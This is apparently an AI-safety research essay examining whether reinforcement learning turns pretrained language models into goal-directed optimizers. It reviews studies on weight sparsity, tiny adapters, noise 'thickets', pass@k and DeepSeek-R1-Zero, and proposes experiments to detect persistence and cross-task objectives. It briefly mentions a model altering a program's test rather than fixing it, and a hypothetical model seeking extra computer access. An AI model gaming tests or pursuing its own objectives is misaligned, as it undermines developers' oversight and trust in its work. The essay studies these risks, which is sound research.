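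Habits learned from many different tasks are less likely to add up to a single objective. When RL always rewards the same outcome, it strengthens habits that all lead to that outcome. Training on thousands of tasks instead strengthens general habits for completing tasks, and the prompt determines which task the model works on. The result could be a model that optimizes very effectively during one task but has no aim that carries over to the next.

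## How far does training move the model?

If optimizers lie close to generative models, as Jozdien suggests, RL has to move a strong language model only a short way to turn it into an optimizer. A short move would also be consistent with RL producing a conditioned predictor, and people who think optimizers are hard to reach could take it as a sign that little has changed. Only a long move would count against Jozdien's suggestion. Researchers have measured the distance in several ways.

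### Counting the weights that change

The simplest way to measure how far RL moves a model is to count the weights it changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten open models and found that 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights did not change. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict written examples of good answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

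Some of the ten models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected texts, as in direct preference optimization, rather than from their own attempts. Most had also been through supervised fine-tuning first, so the count leaves out the weights changed at that stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most useful case for Jozdien's question because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied RL directly to a base model. After more than 8,000 steps, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

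Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models were almost identical to the old ones, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001. On a set of mathematics problems, the restricted model scored 72.2 per cent, slightly better than the original's 69.8. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance. The pretrained model seems to partly determine which weights RL changes.

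The changes were scattered, however. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the rank of a change to the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the change can push the output. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the changes had an average rank above 99 per cent of the maximum, so RL had not just pushed the outputs in one direction. But rank counts even directions in which the push is slight, so a few directions could still account for most of the effect.

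Fewer of a model's weights change when it learns from text it was already likely to write, whether or not the training is RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on a model's own correct answers, 91.2 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, made little difference. In a test on one model, 69.8 per cent of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it.

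Later work traced much of the sparsity to the way computers store numbers. Most developers run language models in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. At a typical setting for RL, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. In their experiments on five models, training computed a change for about 99 per cent of the weights at every step, but about 99 per cent of the stored weights stayed the same. Training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up.

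Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) tested the explanation by repeating their RL in a 32-bit format. The models performed just as well, but the updates were no longer sparse. RL therefore seems to change nearly every weight by a tiny amount, with bfloat16 rounding away most of the changes.

A more careful count still finds that RL changes fewer weights than supervised training does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that RL left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, against 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored any difference below 0.00001, which can be a real change in a very small weight, and that may be one reason why their lowest figure is higher. Part of the remaining difference between RL and supervised training may come from step size, since developers usually take smaller steps in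 RL. In the runs of Miahi and Belilovsky, steps much above the usual size made RL unstable. We can rely on the finding that RL changes the weights by small amounts, but it is much less certain that it changes few of them.

### How few numbers are enough

Another way to measure the move is to restrict it and see how much of the improvement survives. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual method. It leaves each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

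W′ = W + AB,

where A has r columns and B has r rows. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, but with r = 1 there are only 8,000 numbers to train. The pair of thin matrices is called a low-rank adapter.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

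U, Σ and V come from W itself and pick out the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the numbers v. Many matrices in the network can share them, so training may adjust only a handful of numbers, each of which changes millions of weights at once in a pattern that nobody chose.

RL with 13 trainable parameters raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 parameters, it reached 95 per cent. Supervised training reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. RL with even a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points.

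Part of the gain on GSM8K may reflect how the model was tested rather than better mathematics. Under a different procedure in the same paper, the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent and the 13-slider model 91.8, so the choice of procedure mattered about as much as the training. The results on harder problems are better evidence. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 sliders, and to 55.2 when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. Training 13 numbers thus gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87 per cent.

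Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. Byrnes argued from invented probabilities that RL adds only a little information to what pretraining supplies, and this measurement points the same way. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can manage with so little because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards totaled at most 90,000 bits. In supervised training, the model has to predict every word of someone else's solution, including words that have nothing to do with getting the answer right, and nothing in the training marks which words those are. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do equally well.

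A change that takes only 208 bits to describe can still have a large effect on a model's behaviour. That many bits can single out one model from about 10⁶² possible ones, and in the earlier example, one bit was enough to describe the change to a single weight that reversed every answer. The training also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not a pure predictor because it had already learned to follow instructions. Morris and colleagues mention that its pretraining may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more adjustable numbers for the same result. For a related Qwen model that specializes in mathematics, adjusting 196 numbers recovered only 29 per cent of what full training achieved.

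### Good models in the neighbourhood

The measurements so far follow the path that training takes. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked at the surroundings instead. They added random noise to every weight of a model, with no training at all, and tested what came out. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the model's weights, ε for the noise, s for the score on some task and m for the margin of improvement. If 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies beat the original by at least 5 points, the density at m = 5 points is 3 per cent. The noise in each weight came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005.

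Gan and Isola ran the test on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, none of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model matched the original, while 64 per cent of the largest model's copies did as well or better. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 per cent for the smallest model to 60 per cent for the largest. The share of copies that improved by a fixed margin also rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola compare the good solutions around a small model to a few needles in a haystack, and those around a large model to a thicket.

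Luck could account for much of the 64 per cent. Noise that had no real effect on ability would still change which questions the model got wrong, so the copy would match or beat the original about half the time by chance. Much of the rise from 0 to 64 per cent could therefore mean that large models tolerate an amount of noise that badly damages small ones. The densities at a positive margin are harder to explain this way, and so is the success of the training method that Gan and Isola built on them. They generated 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on 200 practice questions, and chose each answer by vote among those 50. On new questions this mostly matched or beat RL that used the same amount of computing.

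Much of the gain came from voting. The best single copy was much weaker than the group of 50, and voting also helped models that had been through RL. Another part of the gain came from formatting. Gan and Isola sorted the gains of a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K. Of these, 19.0 points came from questions where the original model had the right number but wrote it in a form that the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from answers that had been wrong. So about three-fifths of the gain was formatting, and they found that formatting was also a large part of the gain from RL.

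Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, the noisy copies that did best at one task tended to do worse at others, more so in larger models. The original model therefore seems to be a compromise between many tasks, with better models for each task in different directions. If it had been slightly off in the same way for every task, some copies would have been better at all of them.

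The noise moves the weights further than RL does. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps of about 0.000003 each, so a weight that moved the same way every time would end up 0.0012 from where it began, about a quarter of the typical change in the noise experiment. Unlike the noise, RL moves the weights in a chosen direction. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, noise of this size moves the model a total distance of about 436, but typically only about 0.005 along any one direction picked in advance. If improvement depended on a single direction, random noise would almost never produce it. Noise does sometimes improve the model, which suggests that very many directions help.

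Gan and Isola calculated their densities on instruction-trained models, and Morris and colleagues also got their best results on such models, so the thickets might partly result from that training. But Gan and Isola's voting method also improved a base model, OLMo 3, and they could rule out that anyone had deliberately suppressed its abilities because its training data is published. The method achieved almost nothing on networks without any pretraining and did little for very small pretrained ones. In this respect the results fit Jozdien's suggestion, which was only about sufficiently powerful models.

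### One constant push

Why would so many directions help? Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose that a large model already holds the ability for many tasks, and that adapting it mostly means pushing it into a state where it uses one of them. They trained low-rank adapters on 18 language models and recorded how each adapter changed the hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Then they split the change for each input x into two parts,

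F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x),

where F̄ is the average change over all inputs and F̃(x) is whatever is particular to x. On 17 tasks, the average part made up 83 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. When they replaced what the adapter added with its average, the model kept 85 per cent of its improvement.

With the average part removed, the model still kept 61 per cent of the effect, and two other ways of removing it left even more, so either the average part or the rest can produce most of the effect alone.

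Gröger and colleagues ran a more direct test by training only the constant part. The shift adapter is one list of numbers for each layer, which the model adds to the hidden state at every position, whatever the input. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it has about 40,000 numbers, while the low-rank adapter they compared it with has 9.2 million.

| Method | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
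| Base model | 0.620 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |
| Low-rank adapter (rank 8) | 0.745 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |

Because the push is the same for every question, the original network has to compute everything that distinguishes one answer from another. This arrangement looks a lot like the general-purpose search with a replaceable target that Wentworth had in mind, or like a switch that makes one character answer every prompt. Some of the behaviours Gröger and colleagues tested were personas. But a persona that affects every answer is much simpler than an objective that a model pursues through a long series of actions, and they did not test any such objective.

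They also tested rules that no base model could know, including an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table that assigned an answer to each word. The average part of the low-rank adapter kept 74 per cent of the improvement on these rules, compared with 92 per cent on simple operations such as repeating the last word of the input. So the constant push does less when the base model lacks the rule. Still, a shift adapter trained directly on the cipher or the table did as well as a low-rank adapter. Evidently a constant push can add a new rule as well as bring out an existing ability, so its success on a task does not prove that the base model already had the ability.

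The low-rank adapter kept 83 per cent of its gain when it was active only while the model read the question, and 12 per cent when it was active only while the model wrote the answer. This roughly fits the view of training as conditioning, since a prompt also acts before the answer begins. But when Gröger and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt instead of training an adapter, the average change in the hidden states pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the change the adapter made. Training and prompting can lead to similar behaviour through different changes inside the network.

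Closeness in this sense develops during pretraining. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. After 9 billion tokens, a low-rank adapter could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a shift adapter, which applies a constant push, managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the base model had learned enough for the shift adapter to do about as well as the low-rank one.

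The adapters in these comparisons learned from labelled answers and examples of the desired behaviour, not from reward, so they are only indirect evidence about RL. However, Gröger and colleagues cite a study by Sinii and colleagues (2025), who used RL to train one constant vector for each layer and matched fully trained reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. Together with the 13 sliders, this result makes it plausible that adding constant vectors could also reproduce much of RL's effect on how a model does mathematics.

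The proposal also explains the thickets. For each of nine behaviours, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could alter a trained shift before it stopped working. The shift typically kept at least 90 per cent of its effect when they made it 20 per cent weaker or 34 per cent stronger, or turned it by up to 34 degrees. Random noise sometimes landed in the region of working shifts when that region was wide. Their random search found an improved model in 17 per cent of cases for the widest quarter of regions and in none for the narrowest. Even on GSM8K, the search found improvements for only 12 of the 18 models. A thicket around one ability is therefore little reason to expect one around another.

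### Distance in what the model writes

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks on a new task and measured how much skill each lost on an old one. The total size of the weight change explained about a third of the differences between networks. Some lost no skill after a large change, and others lost a lot after a small one. The KL divergence between the original and the trained network on the new task explained 96 per cent of the differences.

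Their main finding is that RL tends to leave a network close to where it started, even without a KL penalty. In the image task, the network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" 60 per cent of the time, "6" 9.9 per cent, "0" 0.1 per cent, and some odd digit 30 per cent. The nearest network that is always right drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in their old proportions, at a distance of −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. Training on labels that mark every even picture "0" would produce a network that is also always right but lies 6.9 nats away. RL tends towards the nearer network because it can only reinforce answers the network already gives.

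The same pattern appeared when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL moved the model less in KL divergence than supervised training did, and it preserved the model's other skills far better. To find out why, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's current output and two from text written elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own output stayed close to the starting model, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. Training on the model's own output, called on-policy training, therefore appears to be what keeps RL near its starting point.

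The advantage comes from the training data, not from RL itself. For the even-or-odd task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate exactly which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original model's outputs, and supervised training on those labels preserved more of the old skill than RL did. Supervised training on an RL-trained model's output did about as well as RL. The number of weights that changed also depended mostly on whose text the model learned from.

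Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of the result. With a pass-or-fail reward, RL converges to whichever always-passing policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the network can represent Dymetman's filtered model, this policy is that model, so RL would produce an exact conditioned predictor even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex family, which means that any mixture of two of them is also available. Dymetman's three-token policies break that assumption, and they collapsed onto a few answers. Real networks aren't guaranteed to satisfy it either, so training may tend toward the filtered model without reaching it.

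If the tendency holds and the base model can both repair a program and alter its test, RL without a penalty would favour the repair, as the filtered model did in the earlier example. But the experiments used fairly short tasks, so they provide little evidence about long ones.

### Whether optimizers are nearby too

In all of these results, a strong model needs only a small change to get better at a particular task. This makes the general idea behind Jozdien's suggestion more believable than it was in 2022, when he had no good argument either way about the distance. But getting better at a task doesn't make a model an optimizer. A model can gain points on GSM8K by putting its answer in the right place on the page, without steering towards anything. Noise that improves a model's chemistry but worsens its stories doesn't give it an aim that it would keep across tasks.

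None of the studies above measures how common goal-directed optimizers are in the neighbourhood of a pretrained model. Gan and Isola's definition works with any score s that researchers know how to measure, so they could study this by replacing the mathematics test with a test of persistence, following Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

For example, the model could be asked to order a spare part through a simulated office computer, with the supplier's website failing partway through in half the trials. If the original model succeeds 40 per cent of the time normally and 10 per cent of the time when the website fails, it keeps a quarter of its success. A noisy copy that scores 40 and 30 keeps three-quarters, so it gets past the obstacle far more often even though it is no better at the ordinary task. The researchers would have to reject copies that score 10 and 10, because they keep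 all of their success only by having become so bad at the ordinary task.

People also have less to fear from a model that persists at a task it was given than from one that pursues an objective of its own. To look for such an objective, the researchers would give each copy many unrelated tasks and check whether it kept steering towards the same outcome without being asked. A copy might have one if it tried to gain more access to the office computer whether its job was to order parts or to correct spelling.

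Luck could easily distort the results. If 5,000 copies each succeed half the time and each gets 200 trials, the luckiest will appear about 13 percentage points better than it is, so the best copies need a second test on new tasks. If none of 5,000 random changes produced an optimizer, the share of such changes that do is probably below 0.06 per cent, but RL could still find one because it does not search at random.

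For that reason, the researchers should also measure persistence during RL itself. They could start from a base model that has seen no other training, reward it for finishing tasks, save a copy every few steps, and plot persistence against the KL divergence from the base model. A control group would learn by supervised training on transcripts of successful attempts until it did as well as the RL-trained models on the tasks without obstacles. If persistence jumped between two neighbouring copies after RL, the buffer zone that Jozdien hoped for would be small at best. If persistence rose slowly, the copies along the way would be the intermediate models that he asked about and could not find. Repeating the procedure with base models of different sizes would test his claim most directly. If larger models became persistent after fewer nats of divergence, then as base models improve, they would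 need to change less to become optimizers in the behavioural sense.

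## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

A small change to the weights may bring out an ability the model gained in pretraining, or it may create a new one. If RL only makes existing answers more likely, any optimizer it produces was already among the base model's possible outputs. Such an optimizer could appear early in training, since RL would have little to add, and developers could look for it beforehand by sampling from the base model many times. But if RL creates new abilities, a long training run could produce an optimizer that developers could not have found with any practical amount of sampling.

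### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a base model with 671 billion weights by rewarding it for correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It also rewarded outputs that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not give the model worked solutions during RL or score its reasoning.

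The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose one answer in 16 is correct. Its advantage is 3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If 12 are correct, each of them gets only 0.58. GRPO thus pushes hardest on rare successes. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

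Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek called one passage containing "wait" an "aha moment". But the company doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which may partly explain the later spikes.

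DeepSeek concluded that RL lets a model develop reasoning strategies by itself, but its paper also gives reasons to doubt that the strategies were new. The pretraining text contained a lot of written reasoning, and some web pages in it contained answers from OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. RL evidently needed something the larger models had and these two lacked, which fits Jozdien's restriction to sufficiently powerful models.

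To rule out copying from other reasoning models, DeepSeek also used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the instruction-trained version. So RL can produce large gains without text from other reasoning models. The model could still have learned to check its work from textbooks and forums, where people check theirs.

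### Where the checking came from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions. Before any RL, the model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work in a fair number of answers. RL made this more frequent, but the answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. *Logic-RL* (2025), which trained a model on logic puzzles, found that reflective words became more common gradually. That model was already checking and exploring alternatives by step 10 of training, which is probably too early for RL to have created the behavior.

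In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL and whose base models almost never used the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while using the word 4 times in 2.4 million tokens, though the prompt format had lowered its base model's score. No similar phrase, such as "hold on" or "let me check", took its place.

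Models learn to use the word "wait" from their training text. The open model OLMo 3 used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main part of pretraining, and 4 times per thousand after a later stage that included written-out reasoning. RL then raised the rate to a peak of 17 per thousand. Of 14 other models that had not used the word, 13 began using it after training on reasoning transcripts.

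RL also changed how OLMo 3 used the habit. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. After RL, the model was better at distinguishing faulty solutions from sound ones, but it was also more likely to write such words overall. This is close to what Byrnes expects, which is that the model learns the moves from text and RL adjusts when it makes them. However, a model can redo a calculation without announcing it, so the 17 models may have learned to check in ways that a word count misses.

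### Counting attempts

A more general way to test whether a base model has an ability is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and a harder one in 1 per cent. RL raises the first figure to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.01. The averages over the two problems are:

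| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Pass@10 | 37% | 50% |
| Pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will usually solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given only a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had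 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include a given answer 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and the researchers could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution. The pattern also held in programming, where a model can't pass a set of tests by guessing.

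After RL, the models solved few problems that they had not solved before. On the 2024 AIME, a model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of 30 problems before RL and 19 after, all among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, another model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including one that it had not solved before.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how surprising the trained model's solutions were, given the base model's probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the base model gave each token. The solutions were among the less surprising texts the base model might have written. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide a decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a solution of 1,000 tokens a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only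 1.4 per cent. RL could therefore have taught the model to take that step every time with little effect on the test result.

Every language model gives some probability to every text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve anything, as would a program that types at random. A claim that the base model already had an ability should therefore say how many attempts it is allowed. A deployed agent often gets only one, because it can't send an email or delete a file many times and keep the best result. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts does not reliably steer towards anything. But RL can bring out abilities that are much rarer than that, because the model makes so many attempts during training. A general trick that the base model tries once in a million answers, whatever the question, would come up about five times in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, even if RL had not yet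 made it more common.

### Longer training

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from pass@k. RL raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points, which the paper considers strong evidence that RL does more than rerank a model's existing responses. But when Yue and colleagues tested models from the same project, the RL-trained models' lead over their base models disappeared as k grew. The example with two problems shows that pass@10 can rise even if RL adds no new abilities.

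The length of training matters more. Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Steps of RL | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. At 128 problems a step, 450 steps go through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times in a run more than twenty times as long. The fall in pass@256 may therefore be due more to repeating a small set of problems than to RL itself, although repetition would not explain the similar results from models that other teams trained on other data.

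*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, is the main work arguing that RL adds abilities. As *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes it, the paper argues that prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Long training is hard to keep stable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), continuing one run caused a large drop in performance on competitive programming, and in other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence rose sharply. The remedy was to reset the training periodically, so that the KL penalty measured distance from the current model instead of an old one.

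DeepSeek did a similar reset every 400 steps. Such resets, like limits on each update, let the policy drift further and further from the base model, so the KL penalty gives the predictor view the least support in the runs most likely to add abilities.

### Putting old skills together

One way to get a new ability is to combine old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They tested this with functions that alter strings of letters. If g doubles the last letter and f reverses the string, then g turns "cat" into "catt" and f turns that into "ttac". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of their functions and gives the model the function names and the input but not the definitions, so the model has to know what each function does. A reward for the right final string reinforces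 the attempts that chain the functions correctly.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that its authors consider in tension with this. They first trained models on worked examples of small algebra problems. For one model, some examples chained two problems, so that the answer to the first was used in the second. Another model saw only unchained problems. Both then had RL on chains of three to five problems. The first learned to solve longer chains, but the second did not improve at all, although it had every separate skill it needed. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at two mathematical skills separately, often with more than 69 per cent accuracy, but the models almost always failed when a problem required both.

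GRPO's dependence on occasional success may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model carries a result correctly from one part of a chain to the next 30 per cent of the time and otherwise makes no mistakes. A chain of three has two such links, so the model succeeds in 9 per cent of attempts, or one or two in every group of 16. If the rate per link is only 0.1 per cent, it succeeds once in a million attempts, and nearly every group contains no successes. RL would appear to teach composition in the first case but not in the second, because only in the first had earlier training made the model able to succeed often enough for RL to improve it.

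The same arithmetic can make better execution of old skills look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the term "Multiplicative Barrier" for the way the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps about once in 56 million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises that figure to 95 per cent, the model will complete them about once in 13 attempts. Sampling the base model k times, for any realistic k, would not have shown that it could solve the longer problem, even though RL added no new kind of step. The paper argues that this is how models come to solve problems they previously could not.

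*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this with counts of individual problems. (RLVR, or RL with verifiable rewards, is a common name for outcome-based RL with automatic checks.) During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others. As training continued, the losses increasingly offset the gains. If a model gains 8 problems in 100 and loses 12, its pass@256 falls, and someone looking only at that total would conclude that it had learned nothing new. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems that it already solved more often could lower pass@256.

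*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting such gains and losses separately, because an increase in pass@1 can hide that the trained model no longer solves some problems the base model solved only occasionally. Those losses matter for an optimizer in the behavioural sense, because a model that has dropped its rarer approaches has fewer ways around an obstacle when its usual approach fails.

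These results suggest that short RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it sometimes did before. Longer RL can enable it to complete tasks that the base model would practically never complete, mainly by making many ordinary steps more reliable. RL could produce an optimizer in the same way, if it made a model reliably check its work and get around obstacles over hundreds of steps, where the base model did so only occasionally. Samples from the base model would then show each of these behaviours, but almost never show them combined and sustained through a long task.

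### Better reasoning without training

If the ability is mostly there already, it should be possible to get it out without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing how they drew text from a base model. They aimed for the power distribution,

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)^α,

where π₀ is the base model and α is greater than 1. This makes likely texts likelier still. It needs no training, no reward and no checker. They report that single answers drawn in this way were on par with those of a leading RL method, and sometimes better.

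*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the method differs from simply favouring likely tokens because it sharpens the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 60 per cent, spread evenly over six continuations, and the second has 40 per cent, all on one continuation. With α = 4, sharpening only the choice of opening gives the first way 84 per cent. Sharpening whole texts gives the second way 98 per cent, because its one continuation is four times as likely as any of the others. The method therefore favours openings with a few likely continuations over openings with many unlikely ones, which takes some looking ahead.

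Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program repeatedly picks a place in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the old and new versions are. This is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times as fast. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

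The result fits the predictor view closely. If RL with a KL penalty used the base model's own confidence, ln π₀(x), as the reward, the best policy would be proportional to π₀(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/3, that is the power distribution with α = 4. If sampling from this distribution is enough to match RL on mathematics, a high score after RL is poor evidence that training has given the model an objective.

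It is unclear how far power sampling matches RL. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to a base model with 4 billion weights. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the model scored 13.8 per cent, against 13.3 when it always took the most likely token. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.0 against 11.1. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Power sampling can help only where the model's more likely solutions also tend to be correct, and on hard problems a mistake may be more likely than the right answer. RL would also reinforce an unusual plan that works, whereas power sampling would not favour it, because it depends on likelihood and not on results.

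### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the value of RL theoretically in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Developers with data on people's preferences can train a language model on the data directly, or they can use RL from human feedback, which first uses the data to train a reward model that scores the language model's outputs. RL from human feedback gives the best results, even though passing the data through a reward model can only lose information and the text that the language model writes during RL adds none.

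The best-supported explanation that Swamy and colleagues examined is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. Checking a completed sudoku means looking through 27 rows, columns and boxes, while completing one may take a long search. A simple checker is also easier to learn from limited data than a good policy is. Once RL has the checker, it can limit its search to policies that are optimal for some fairly simple checker. In a hypothetical case where 20 bits are enough to describe any such checker and each has one best policy, there are about a million candidates, compared with about 10³⁰¹ if describing an arbitrary policy takes 1,000 bits.

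RL can add abilities without adding information. AlphaZero's skill at chess follows from the rules, which fit on a page, but working it out took an enormous number of games. In outcome-based RL, developers often write the answer checker themselves, for instance as a set of program tests, so they don't have to learn it from data.

On this account, RL is good at finding policies that maximize a simple reward. Such policies are optimizers in the formal sense, though they need not search internally. The account gives people who expect an optimizer a reason to think that training has to search through fewer candidates than the number of possible policies suggests. Having fewer candidates helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and the resulting policy is optimal for the checker the developers have, which may differ from the one they wanted.

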